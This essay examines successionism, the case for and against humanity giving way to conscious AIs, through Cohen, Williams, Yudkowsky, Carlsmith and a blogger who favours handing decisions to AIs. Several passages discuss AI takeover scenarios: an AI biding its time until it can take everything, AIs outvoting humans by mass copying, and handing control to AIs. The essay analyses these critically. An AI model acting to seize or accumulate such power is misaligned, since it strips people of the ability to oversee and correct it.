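The comparison with families is open to question. A father has usually spent years looking after his children, but nobody alive has any history with the people of the year 3000. Saying that biology produced the preference doesn't help much either, because biology also gives people an urge to hurt their rivals, and most of them try to control it. A preference for one's family differs because most people still endorse it after thinking about where it came from. Panickssery would need to show that the same is true of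 a preference for humans, and some successionists say it isn't true of them.

Panickssery is loyal to humans but accepts very gradual change if each generation comes from the last and has its approval. She contrasts the evolution of chimpanzees into humans with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She would even consider a fast computer simulation of her family and their descendants, provided that everyone in it truly lived. She sets this condition because she values her children for themselves and not just for the grandchildren they might have.

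So she is loyal to a lineage more than to a kind of body, and people can disagree about what belongs to a lineage. Sutton compares AIs to children, and an AI trained on human writing does descend from humans in a sense. But none of the people whose words it learned were its parents, and most of them never approved its creation. Even if parents in each generation approve of how their children differ from them, the family may eventually have values that would have horrified the first generation.

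### Keeping what already exists

Someone can also object to replacement without favouring their own kind. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias, distinct from conservative politics, towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. This would explain why it was wrong to burn the Rembrandt to make room for a slightly better painting.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* identifies three grounds for Cohen's bias. A thing can matter to people because of their relationship to it, as humanity does to Panickssery. It can also matter as the particular thing it is, apart from how much value it contains. And people should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to be shaped. On the second ground, someone who regards humans only as containers for happiness, to be exchanged for better ones,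 fails to value them properly.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has similarly argued that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. A woman who loves choral music usually hopes people will keep singing after she dies, and she might be unsure whether a choir of AIs would satisfy that hope.

Realists can accept all this, since it could be an objective truth that valuable things deserve preservation. Loyalty gives humans a reason to protect humanity, but this truth would give AIs one too. It would also give humans a reason to protect any conscious AIs they had already made. The argument favours whoever already exists, which at present means humans and other animals.

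Cohen's bias is not absolute, and it is hard to say how much extra value would justify a replacement. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, also points out that consequentialists can explain many of the examples without this bias by treating historical significance as part of a thing's value. The painting that replaced the Rembrandt would then lack something the Rembrandt had, so it might not be better. Humans similarly have a history that no AI could acquire by being built well. But if this history just adds to the total value, enough happy AIs could outweigh it. Sass allows that people may still have stronger reasons to preserve historically significant things than to create new ones.

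Another worry is that people simply like what they are used to. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid this by arguing that certain properties of a thing, rather than its mere existence, can make it worth conserving. One way to test the preference for humanity is to imagine that AIs had lived on Earth for a million years and were considering replacing themselves with humans. Someone who thinks the AIs would have good reason to decide against it is applying Cohen's principle consistently, but anyone who thinks they ought to make way for humans favours humanity for some other reason.

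### Standards that belong to a mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky told a story about aliens who care about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They approve of heaps of 7 or 13 and dislike heaps of 8 or 9. The correct sizes are the prime numbers, though the aliens do not describe them that way. An alien who approves a heap of 91 has made a mistake, because 91 is 7 times 13. But a human who understands prime numbers and doesn't care how anyone sorts pebbles has made no mistake in arithmetic.

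Yudkowsky uses the aliens to illustrate the view that humans who call an act wrong are judging it by human standards, just as aliens who call a heap wrong are judging it by theirs. The two judgments do not contradict each other, since they are answers to different questions. If an AI with its own standards concluded that humans should no longer exist, that would not show that humans are wrong to think they should.

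This argument depends on anti-realism, because it includes the claim that no further standard binds both humans and pebble sorters. It does not imply that morality is whatever people happen to want. On Yudkowsky's view, a pill that made everyone enjoy murder would not make murder right, because people now use "right" to refer to standards that the pill would not change.

The argument works best against an AI with alien values, which few successionists want. A successor that cared about love, knowledge and happiness for roughly human reasons would be more like a pebble sorter who is better at arithmetic. If it concluded that replacing humanity was best, people would have to consider whether they were mistaken by their own standards. Humans who disagree with each other, such as Shiller and his critics, may also share enough values for one side to be wrong about what those values imply.

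### The wishes of people now alive

On one view, human preferences deserve weight simply because people have them. When a town decides what to do with a disused railway, its residents' wishes matter even if an architect thinks they have poor taste. Similarly, if most people want humanity to continue, that is a reason to let it continue. People can hold this view without deciding whether moral truths depend on minds, and many utilitarians would accept it. They would say that AIs who do not yet exist have no preferences to weigh, though some would add that creating happy AIs is good for other reasons.

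Other people's wishes can outweigh a preference for a human future. If human preferences count only because someone has them, the preferences of conscious AIs should count too once such AIs exist. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns against taking the number literally. Counting everyone's wishes equally would then leave humans with almost no say. The argument that people may prefer a human future is therefore much stronger before they create such minds than afterwards.

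Some preferences may also deserve little weight because they concern other people's lives, such as a man's wish that his neighbours all belong to one race. His wish to have children concerns his own life, and the human wish to survive and have descendants is more like that. Humans who want every distant galaxy to remain free of AIs have a weaker claim, since what happens there will hardly affect them.

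How many people want a human future depends on what alternative they have in mind. A Vox reporter thinks the average person would probably find the symposium's ideas repugnant, but that is a judgement rather than a measurement. A survey asking whether AI should replace humanity would not settle the matter either, because people might imagine mass killing or machines that feel nothing. A useful survey would have to describe a peaceful world of conscious, flourishing AIs and ask whether people still preferred a human one. It could also ask whether they thought the AI world was worse or just did not want it, to separate opinions about what is best from loyalty to humanity.

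### The comparison with racism

Page called Musk a specieist in their quarrel, and the philosopher Peter Singer has made the same charge against people who value humans as such. Singer thinks that whether people may kill a creature depends on its own characteristics, such as self-awareness and the ability to suffer. In his view, "she's human" is no better a reason against killing someone than "she's white". Another critic, Jeff McMahan, argues that sharing a species is merely a biological relation, more like sharing a race than being someone's parent.

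Williams replies that racists have seldom treated race alone as a sufficient reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, and these claims helped keep them in power. People who rush to a burning building do not rely on similar claims about animals. Williams accepts that this difference does not prove their attitude innocent. A critic could say that the prejudice goes so deep that nobody has ever had to invent excuses for it.

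Williams also argues that a white man is already prejudiced if he thinks the only question about other races is how "we" should treat "them", because people of other races can answer him. With animals, Williams says, that can be the only question, because they cannot argue. This defence of treating animals differently would not cover AIs, which can already produce arguments. If some future AIs were conscious and asked humans to justify themselves, they would be more like the people of other races in Williams's example than like animals.

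Williams himself considered an example in which the other creatures can argue with humans. Aliens arrive who are reasonable, kind and quite good-looking. They have long experience of running peaceful societies and have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble. So they propose to manage humans and painlessly rid them of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans want to cooperate, while others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to a people defending its identity against a more powerful one. He thinks loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea that humans already have but seldom need to state, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to a different species.

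Williams then considers a harder case, in which the aliens conclude, after careful study, that humans will never improve and that this part of the universe would be better without them. People who want to rise above every human prejudice might have to agree, because any hesitation might be another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

The example is powerful, but removing people may seem wrong because doing so against their will would violate their rights. A test of loyalty should be a case where nobody's rights are at stake. For instance, the aliens might offer everyone a long and happy life if they agreed to have no children, and leave alone anyone who refused. A woman who refused because she wanted humanity to continue would not seem to be acting like a racist employer. She would not be denying the aliens anything they had a right to,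 even if her descendants used land that the aliens could have used better.

Someone might object that people who want their country to stay white can describe their wish in the same terms. Williams notes that many people distrust loyalty within dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, within weaker ones. He doesn't try to explain why, but one plausible explanation is that powerful groups can use loyalty to exclude others, while weaker groups may need it to survive. If that is right, loyalty to humanity is most suspect while humans control animals and AIs, and easiest to defend if AIs become far more powerful than people. Someone who wants humanity to survive such a change has something in common with the last speakers of a language, but someone who uses the same loyalty to justify making conscious AIs suffer has more in common with a racist.

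The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against this objection. Being human is an accident, but so is having particular parents, and few people think this weakens a child's claim on them.

Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on a disputed view of reasons, which holds that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. If Savulescu is right to doubt this view, humans might have reason to give way to better beings even if nothing they cared about supported it. The dispute is then about whether people should be guided by what they care about now or by what they would care about if they were wiser.

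### The challenge from a wiser self

Bentham's Bulldog describes an environmentalist who wants to preserve nature and does not much mind whether some other aim turns out to be morally better. She cares about the good *de re* rather than *de dicto*. Bentham's Bulldog argues that someone who wants a human future in this way has a reason to follow an AI that has discovered a higher good, even though they may not see one.

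Bentham's Bulldog argues that if you know further reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you have reason to pursue it now. Similarly, if your drink is poisoned, you have a reason not to drink it even if you don't know about the poison. If some things are objectively worth caring about, your idealised self would care about them because they are good, and its approval wouldn't be what makes them good. On this view, someone whose present aims conflict with these values should change those aims.

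Bentham's Bulldog thinks the problem disappears if nothing is objectively valuable, because reflective AIs would then pursue an improved version of human values. The conflict would arise only for people who believe in moral facts but are not moved by them, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks there are few such people.

A sceptic might fear that reflection would push people to make their values too coherent. For instance, careful reasoning might lead them to accept the "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if rationality requires coherent values, people should welcome this pressure, and if it doesn't, an AI that was good at philosophy would see no need to impose coherence.

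Bentham's Bulldog argues that human values will change greatly over long periods unless someone locks them in, and that locking them in would be as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their values on everyone after them. Without careful moral reflection, the values that survive will probably be those that spread best. People who fear an alien future therefore cannot avoid one just by refusing to let AIs reflect.

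The poisoned drink example is persuasive because the drinker already wants to live, and new information shows her that drinking would defeat that aim. The environmentalist's case is different if reflection would make her care about, say, mathematical beauty instead of forests, because nobody has shown her that she was wrong about the forests. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, suspects that people find idealised preferences appealing partly because they have simple mistakes like the drinker's in mind. His own example is a man who wants his puppy to be happy but would stop caring if he knew that it was an unfeeling robot.

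Besides correcting such mistakes, reflection can change what someone cares about. Carlsmith also describes a woman who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she realised it came from a wish to impress her friend. Her case gives Bentham's Bulldog some support, since her attachment to the cause would not survive. Yet the authority for rejecting it still comes partly from her, because she already dislikes holding opinions for that sort of reason.

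The harder problem is deciding which wiser self should have authority. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something he cannot explain to a human. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it is probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be an enormous mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether he is hearing from a wiser self or from an alien that used to be him.

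A realist can say that galaxy Joe is wise if he has found the moral truth. Subjectivists who define value by idealised preferences cannot use this test, because they take his preferences to determine what is valuable. They have to say which ways of changing a person count as improvements. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may consider it brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had improved her understanding. She cannot consult her idealised self for an answer until someone has decided whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel.

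An AI whose program contained a list of its final goals could check whether reflection had preserved them, but humans have no such list. Their beliefs, values and habits are tangled together, so there may be no fact about which of several possible wiser selves is the true successor to the present one. Carlsmith concludes that people may give different hypothetical selves different amounts of authority, but that they cannot avoid choosing and have to create themselves, often here and now.

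This is a better defence of concern for the good *de re*. The man buying his partner a birthday present isn't trying to give it to whoever deserves it most, so he can learn that his wiser self would spend the money differently and still buy the present. Similarly, learning what her wiser self thinks might make a person who loves humanity doubt some of her beliefs about humans without giving her a reason to stop loving them.

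Bentham's Bulldog also seems to underestimate how many people feel this way. The same essay predicts people would ignore an AI's most uncomfortable moral advice, which suggests few of them care much about doing whatever is best. Realists might not follow the moral facts if it meant losing everything they love, even if they say they would follow them anywhere.

The reply about coherence is also too hasty, because people may want their values to be coherent only up to a point, and may prefer an occasional inconsistency to the repugnant conclusion. An AI could fail to respect this preference even if it was good at philosophy, especially if its makers had rewarded it for tidy theories.

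Moral realism still poses a partial challenge to this view. If some moral truths give everyone reasons, loving something does not exempt a person from them. Slaveholders may have loved their way of life, but they still had decisive reason to give it up. Likewise, if insisting on a human future were objectively wrong, it would be wrong even for people who cared about that future. But realism alone does not imply that it is wrong. The moral truth might include a right to favour one's own kind or a duty to preserve existing things of value. If so, an AI that discovered the truth would tell people that they could keep their human future.

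Anti-realists should listen to a wiser adviser too, because preferences often depend on beliefs. Someone who wants humans to continue only because she thinks AIs cannot feel anything should want to know if she is wrong. If she would want humans to continue even if AIs could feel, learning that they can might change how she treats them, but she would still hope for a human future.

### How much weight partiality can carry

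Many people would accept some preference for humans but not an unlimited one. The simplest way to express such a preference is to multiply human welfare by a fixed number, *k*. If the human future contains welfare *H* and the alternative contains *A*, someone partial to humans prefers the human future when *kH* is greater than *A*. In the earlier comparison of three futures, people had total welfare of 800 billion, while conscious AIs using the same resources had either 2,000 billion or 9,000 billion. Preferring the human future would require *k* to be above 2.5 in the first case and above 11.25 in the second.

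Doubt about whether the AIs are conscious reduces these numbers. If there is only a 10% chance that the happier AIs feel anything, their expected welfare is 900 billion, and a *k* of 1.2 is enough. A person who is sceptical enough about machine consciousness can therefore favour humans with very little partiality, though she may have to change her mind if the evidence for it becomes stronger.

A fixed multiplier fails when the alternative is large enough. If there were a quadrillion AIs for every human, with lives as good as human ones, *k* would have to exceed a quadrillion to favor the human future. Someone who applied that multiplier consistently would spare one person a headache rather than spare a trillion AIs the same headache. A multiplier large enough to protect humanity in every comparison would justify terrible treatment of AIs in everyday life.

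The result is different if impartial value is capped. Suppose a future with total welfare *W*, in billions, has an impartial value of 1,000*W*/(*W* + 1,000), which approaches but never reaches 1,000. The human future then scores about 444, and AI futures with total welfare of 2,000 and 9,000 score about 667 and 900. If human survival adds a fixed bonus of more than about 556, the human future scores over 1,000, so no number of happy AIs can beat it. With a smaller bonus, it can still lose to an AI future with enough welfare.

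A constraint limits what people or AIs may do but does not rank the results. For example, it might forbid replacing people against their will, however much welfare this would create. The table shows which future each approach favours. The last column assumes that the alternative has a quadrillion times as much welfare as the human future.

| Approach | AIs at 2,000 | AIs at 9,000 | AIs at a quadrillion times the human total |
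|---|---|---|---|
| No partiality | AIs | AIs | AIs |
| Human welfare × 3 | Humans | AIs | AIs |
| Human welfare × 12 | Humans | Humans | AIs |
| Cap, with a bonus of 300 | Humans | AIs | AIs |
| Cap, with a bonus of 600 | Humans | Humans | Humans |
| Constraint on forced replacement | Forbids force | Forbids force | Forbids force |

The cap has a serious drawback if it also applies to suffering. Once there was enough misery in the universe, making another trillion AIs miserable would hardly make things worse. A defender could cap only the value of good things, but would then have to explain why more happiness eventually stops mattering while more suffering keeps mattering.

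The constraint gives nobody a reason to object if humanity slowly and willingly dies out. Its defenders must also decide whether any benefit could be large enough to override it. Bentham's Bulldog argues that giving AIs most decisions could benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a political voice, and that this would outweigh the loss. Defenders of a strict constraint will deny that such gains can be weighed against a person's rights, but those who think the constraint can give way at some point must still compare numbers, though perhaps very large ones.

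The approaches also imply different shares of the universe for humans. If every star could support either people or AIs in the proportions used above, someone who multiplied human welfare by 12 would want people around every star. Someone who gave a fixed bonus for humanity's survival could accept people around only one star, as long as they were secure, and AIs around the rest. The wish to keep humanity in existence fits the fixed bonus better, since one lasting human civilisation would satisfy it.

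## How people may fight for their values, and how they might share the future

Someone who has every right to prefer a human future must still ask what they may do to bring it about. A farmer who wants her grandchildren to have the farm may leave it to them in her will, but she may not poison the neighbour who hopes to buy it, however much she loves her grandchildren.

### From argument to force

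Honest persuasion needs the least justification because it leaves listeners free to disagree. A woman may argue for a human future whether or not she is right. A group may do the same, but if it owns most of the newspapers or runs a million chatbots, its listeners might be less free to disagree than they seem.

Voting binds even the people who lose. They can usually accept the result if they had a vote too, keep their basic rights and may try to reverse it later. Campaigners can also try to influence such decisions from outside. In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", for example, people pressed a preference by political means, and those who disagree can do the same.

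A bargain gets its legitimacy from the consent of the people who make it, so it cannot justify burdens they impose on anyone else. Two companies that divide the market for digital workers have not asked the workers for their consent. When governments sign a treaty on behalf of all of humanity, many of the people it binds have had no say in it either.

One person can easily justify refusing to build something. An engineer may leave a company whose product she thinks will replace humanity, and on most views she doesn't wrong the AI she declined to build, because it doesn't exist. Her company may refuse too. Humanity as a whole would find it much harder to refuse, because a few people who keep building can undo everyone else's restraint. To prevent that, most people would have to coerce the rest into stopping.

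Shaping the values of new minds is harder to judge. Parents shape their children's values without asking permission, but they have limited control over what a child becomes. Other adults also influence the child, and the child can rebel. A company that trains an AI has more control than any parent, and a generation that trained all the AIs that would ever matter would have even more.

Coercion is easiest to justify as defence. In Carlsmith's example, you may kill five people who break into your house to kill you, if you have no other way to survive. But if you are dying and can only reach the hospital in time by running over five people in the road, you must not do it, because they aren't attacking you.

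Groups can also appeal to defence to justify force. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith says that most people would want someone to stop terrorists from making a germ that could kill nearly everyone, and that many would say the same about a group that created an equal risk by accident. He adds that governments can use such dangers as an excuse to expand their power, so it matters a great deal whether the danger is real. Two people who agree on when force is justified could still disagree about banning superintelligence if only one of them expects it to kill everyone.

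Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that humans also weaken their claim to self-defence against AI by making the AIs they fear, without enough care and not always for admirable reasons. A man who breeds fierce dogs for money may still defend himself when one attacks him, but he has less right to complain than a passer-by would.

### From distrusting AI to distrusting everyone

Carlsmith's series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* is largely about how a reasonable fear of AI can turn into a wish to control everything. In a Stanford lecture summarizing the series, he traces the fear to an outlook he calls deep atheism. On this outlook, the universe is indifferent to what is good, and greater intelligence does not make a mind care about it. Competition can't be trusted to produce a good future either, since it rewards power. The future will therefore be good only if someone steers it that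 way, and anyone with different values will steer it somewhere else.

This reasoning applies to people as well as machines. If slightly wrong values would ruin the future, other people's values may be wrong enough to ruin it. Carlsmith imagines making your mother or your best friend superintelligent and letting her rearrange all the matter in the universe. Her ideal universe might be as worthless to you as one full of paperclips. Perhaps humans would agree closely enough after reflection, but he says he has not heard an argument that shows it. If they would not, the only person you can fully trust with the universe is yourself, and the argument for keeping AIs from seizing power becomes an argument for seizing it first.

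Utilitarians face a similar problem even if they distrust nobody, because human bodies are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, kill everyone for the same reason as a paperclip maximiser, despite having a much nicer goal.

Carlsmith does not conclude that the fear of AI is mistaken, since a claim can be true even if people could use it to justify something frightening. He also warns against the opposite error with the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to be gentle with grizzly bears. Treadwell camped among them in Alaska without a fence or bear spray, and one ate him. An AI might likewise deserve respect and still be dangerous.

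One way to resist the slide is to seek a balance of power instead of the right person to put in charge. Carlsmith told Patel that the goal should be a balance in which no single failure is fatal. Building many AIs would not be enough. If nobody can control their own AI, a dozen AIs may check one another while none works for humans. The AIs could also fail together, because companies that use the same training methods are likely to make the same mistakes.

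### Boundaries and tolerance

The slide also depends on treating anyone with different values as an enemy. Carlsmith replies that humans have long experience of living with people whose values they don't share. Part of doing so is what he calls niceness, giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. If aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, whatever they would do with their lives. He doesn't claim that only preferences matter, partly because that view would give weight to the wishes of sadists.

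Another part is liberalism, in the philosophical sense of letting people with different values live side by side. Liberals divide the world into areas that belong to different people and mostly leave each owner alone. Even if your neighbour watches bad television every evening when he would enjoy Mozart more, you may not break in and change the channel. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish to control what others do with what is properly theirs. Theories that rank whole worlds by their goodness tend to produce such preferences, because what your neighbour does at home is part of the world they rank.

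To test how far tolerance should go, he imagines a group of humans whose main wish is to make paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens. By ordinary liberal standards, they are no more of a problem than stamp collectors. But they are also clever and hard-working, and their trade makes everyone richer. Their numbers grow quickly, they own more and more of the economy, and they eventually become more powerful than everyone else combined. They still respect everyone's rights, and other people have ample space for their own projects, but most of the universe becomes paperclips.

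Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he insists that it is a very different kind of catastrophe from murder. The paperclip lovers have attacked nobody, and the distant galaxies did not belong to humanity. He compares the contest to two countries racing to settle empty land. Other people may compete for the galaxies, but they may not use the methods that would be justified against an invader, because that would make them the aggressors.

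The fear of AI conflates these two catastrophes. People may use force against an AI that kills them for their atoms, even if they know nothing about moral theory, because it is attacking them. An AI that earns its wealth honestly and spends it on something worthless is a competitor. Carlsmith warns that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for force, the more they invite either violence or uniformity.

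Tolerance has limits inside the boundaries too, so nobody may torture a child even in their own home. Carlsmith notes that in *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by Yudkowsky, humans decide to intervene by force against aliens who eat their own conscious children. He thinks it would be harder to justify attacking peaceful aliens who spent their resources on paperclips. He would extend the ban on torture to digital minds, which people may one day be able to abuse on their own computers. Enforcing that ban could require the state to inspect every private computer, which liberals would normally hate.

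He also concedes that a society could follow liberal rules and end badly. Conscious beings might lose their property to more efficient unconscious ones through fair contracts, and then die out without anybody breaking a law. So people who care about love and joy need enough power to preserve them, and must be willing to use it.

Tolerance towards AIs may also have practical benefits. Carlsmith observes that tolerance is most useful between parties of roughly equal power, because each can gain from peace and lose from a fight. He thinks this may describe humans and AIs at some important stages, even if AIs later become far stronger. An AI that could count on a fair share of the future would then have a reason to help humans build that future. This would not restrain an AI that expected to become strong enough to take everything and was willing to wait.

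### When anyone can make a voter

These norms come from a world in which minds are scarce. A human takes about eighteen years to become a voter, and may then vote differently from her parents. Suppose a country with ten million human voters gives the vote to every conscious AI. A company with enough computers could make eleven million copies of one AI in an afternoon and win the next election. It could do this without theft or deception, and only a company with more computers could outvote it.

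A country could count all copies of an AI as one voter, but the copies might soon lead different lives and come to disagree. It could keep a fixed share of seats for humans, which would make each AI's vote count for less. Or it could limit how many minds anyone may create. The limit would restrict people's freedom, but if the country adopts it early enough, no existing mind loses a vote. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky's main advice was not to create AIs with moral status and different values until people are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees but worries that people will need a better plan, and he doesn't offer one.

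Rules for digital minds would also need a test for which AIs count. Carlsmith is unusually willing to tolerate and respect AIs that may not be conscious. He doubts that current ideas about consciousness are clear enough to settle who has rights, and points out that cooperation works whether or not the other party feels anything. That is a good reason to keep a promise to an AI but a weaker reason to give it a vote, since millions of unfeeling voters could then outvote everyone who can suffer from the result.

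### Whether securing present values is tyranny

A generation that fixed the values of all future minds would have enormous power over people who could never object. C. S. Lewis described this danger in *The Abolition of Man* (Lewis, 1943), where he argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. He warns that once science can reshape human nature, a few planners, whom he calls the Conditioners, will decide what later generations think is good and evil. Each generation has some influence over the next, but one that could do this would rule all later ones.

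Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and thought that planners who rejected it would behave like tyrants. Speaking to Patel, Carlsmith accepts much of Lewis's prediction, reasoning that if science comes to control nature, and humans are part of nature, then science will come to control humans. But he denies that people with this power need Lewis's metaphysics to behave decently. Anti-realists can also distinguish better ways of influencing someone, such as honest argument, from worse ones, such as brainwashing.

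That distinction is hard to apply to a mind that does not exist yet. Until its makers give it values and a way of reasoning, there is nobody to persuade, and the motives they choose for it are the ones it will later use to judge what they did. In his lecture, Carlsmith adds that developers already treat AIs in ways that would be repugnant if done to humans, and that this may become a serious wrong if AIs come to have moral status.

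People who build an AI can at least leave it able to discover their mistakes. In his talk with Patel, Carlsmith advised people who would want to know if their religion were false not to build it into an AI. An AI that always had to assume a falsehood would reach distorted conclusions about everything connected with that falsehood. The same advice could apply to factual beliefs that support moral ones, such as the belief that no machine can suffer.

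Patel goes further. He suspects that people who worry about AI defend a modest aim, keeping AIs from killing everyone, but really want something much larger, to stop history from going where it otherwise would. He compares this to Stalin's campaign against the kulaks, the richer peasants. The campaign caused a famine and nearly brought down the regime, but the regime's leaders thought they had to keep a rival way of life from overwhelming theirs. In the same conversation, Carlsmith admits that discussions of AI often mix the two aims. He thinks self-defence supports the modest aim, but steering the far future needs its own justification. He also says that nearly everyone who wants AI to share human values wants to leave room for moral progress.

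The usual reply to the charge of tyranny is that letting values drift is also a choice. Parents who refuse to teach their child any values leave her to be influenced by advertisers and other children. If Bentham's Bulldog is right that drifting values tend towards whatever spreads best, people who let this happen could not claim that later generations had chosen freely.

This reply shows that people cannot avoid responsibility by doing nothing, but it does not make the two choices equal. Unlike descendants with locked-in values, those whose values have drifted can still change them, as long as nobody locks them in first. That difference disappears if drift is likely to end with another group locking in worse values, and then even someone who hates lock-in might want to lock in their own values first. A would-be tyrant can use the same excuse, so anyone who offers it should have strong evidence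 that the other group exists and is close to succeeding.

Some kinds of lock-in are less oppressive than others. A constitution that protects free speech and elections limits what later generations can do, but unlike one that fixes the correct diet or religion, it also protects the means by which they change their minds. The Bentham's Bulldog essay considers fixing only the most important values and letting the rest change, but objects that a permanent mistake would do the most damage on the most important questions. Protecting ways of correcting mistakes avoids much of that objection, but not all of it, because a future majority might use free elections to enslave a minority, and most people would want to rule that out permanently.

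Even a protected procedure depends on people who are willing to follow it. Carlsmith told Patel that free speech works only if enough citizens care about the truth, and democracy only if enough of them are decent. A generation that wanted to leave its successors only fair procedures would still have to raise them, or build them, to respect those procedures.

### Whether handoff would disenfranchise humans

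Many people would object to handing most high-stakes decisions from humans to AIs, even if the AIs decided well. They might compare it to living under a kind dictator. Bentham's Bulldog, who favors handoff, replies that refusing could disenfranchise far more beings, because nearly all future minds may be digital. With ten billion humans and a trillion digital minds, a humans-only vote would exclude about 99% of the population, while giving every mind one vote would leave humans with about 1% of the votes. In the essay on handoff, giving digital minds economic and political rights is one of the more promising ways to bring handoff about, and it fits the liberal tradition of extending rights to those who lack them.

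This is a good argument against creating a trillion minds and giving them no say, but a weaker one for handoff. A society could exclude fewer minds by creating fewer, since minds that were never created have not lost a vote. Giving every digital mind a vote is also different from letting the wisest AIs decide. A trillion ordinary digital minds ruled by a few superintelligences would be as disenfranchised as the humans, unless they could vote their rulers out.

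Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that having a vote matters much in itself, as opposed to how good the decisions are. People already let elected representatives decide for them, the argument goes, few people mind that children cannot vote, and nobody asks the public to choose which cancer treatments to develop. But voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up and get the vote, and patients can refuse a treatment. Humans who had permanently handed over control would have no similar recourse. The proposal for a legal way to take back control, at least while handoff is new, answers part of this objection if the AIs would obey the law.

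The essay also argues that if taking power away from humans would be wrong, AIs that were good at ethics would know it and would leave people more freedom. This helps only if people have already built such AIs, and someone who worries about disenfranchisement may want a vote because she is not sure they have.

Carlsmith considers who should have a say by examining Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what all living humans would want if they knew more and thought better, and would act on whatever they agreed about. Yudkowsky wanted the AI's programmers to include everyone, even if they had the power to include only themselves, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith asks why these reasons should apply only to humans. If the world already contains AIs that matter morally, excluding them because they aren't human looks like prejudice.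 If having different values were grounds for excluding them, it would also be grounds for excluding many humans, and in the end everyone but the programmers.

Someone who thinks loyalty to humanity is legitimate can answer that favouring humans need not be prejudice. Such loyalty may justify giving humans somewhat more weight, or a territory of their own. It is harder to see how it could justify giving conscious AIs no say in a world they share, since loyalty to family does not entitle people to deny their neighbours a say.

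Bentham's Bulldog proposes giving humans roughly a territory of their own. They would keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and reflective AIs would decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Humans would be giving up something that few of them want, because most people care mainly about what happens near Earth and in the next few centuries, and reaching most of space would take far longer.

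### Trading between moral views

The proposal is an example of moral trade, an exchange between people with different moral views that each of them thinks makes the world better. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping rubbish. Both now think the world is better, although neither has changed the other's mind. Trade can also give a small group most of what it wants. A millionaire who loves Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's money, because most owners would prefer the cash.

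The same thing could happen with galaxies. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that environmentalists might keep Earth while utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible, take distant galaxies. To see how much both could gain, suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. Group A has 90% of the power and cares only about the home galaxy. Group B has the other 10% and values all galaxies equally. If they split every galaxy in proportion to their power, A controls 90% of the home galaxy and so gets 90% of what it wants. B controls 10% of each galaxy and so gets 10% of what it wants.

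Now suppose B gives A its tenth of the home galaxy in exchange for A's share of the other 999. A then has everything it wants, and B has 999 of the 1,000 galaxies. B gave up a tenth of a galaxy for about 899 that A had no use for. B could end up with the same 999 galaxies even if it had started with only a thousandth of the power, since it would still own a small piece of the one galaxy A cares about.

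The gain depends on A caring about nothing beyond the home galaxy. Suppose instead that A values the home galaxy as much as the other 999 combined. The last tenth of the home galaxy is then worth 5% of what A wants, so A would give up at most about 100 of its 899 distant galaxies for it. B can therefore get no more than about 20% of what it wants. If they agree on a trade that benefits both, A might get 92.5% of what it wants and B 15%.

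If both groups value all galaxies equally and want to use them differently, this kind of trade achieves nothing. A loses as much from giving up a galaxy as B gains, so A keeps 90% and B keeps 10%. Forethought points out that two groups with similar values may be worse off than two with very different values. For example, people who worship different gods both want temples, so they may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

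The two groups could still gain if they found a use for galaxies that pleased both. Forethought calls this a hybrid good, and gives the example of minds that are both blissful and wise, which might satisfy people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. Suppose each group values a galaxy of such minds at 60% of an ideal one. If the groups devote 200 galaxies to these minds and A uses the other 800 as it likes, A gets the equivalent of 920 ideal galaxies and B gets 120, up from 900 and 100. If each group valued the hybrid at only 50%, neither would gain.

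| What the groups want | A after the deal | B after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A wants only the home galaxy | 100% | 99.9% |
| Home galaxy is half of what A wants | 92.5% | 15% |
| Both want every galaxy, with no shared use | 90% | 10% |
| Both want every galaxy, and a shared use is worth 60% to each | 92% | 12% |

Without a deal, A gets 90% and B gets 10% in every row. Forethought doubts that good hybrids will be common when both sides value resources without limit, because each side's best use of a galaxy is likely to be very specific.

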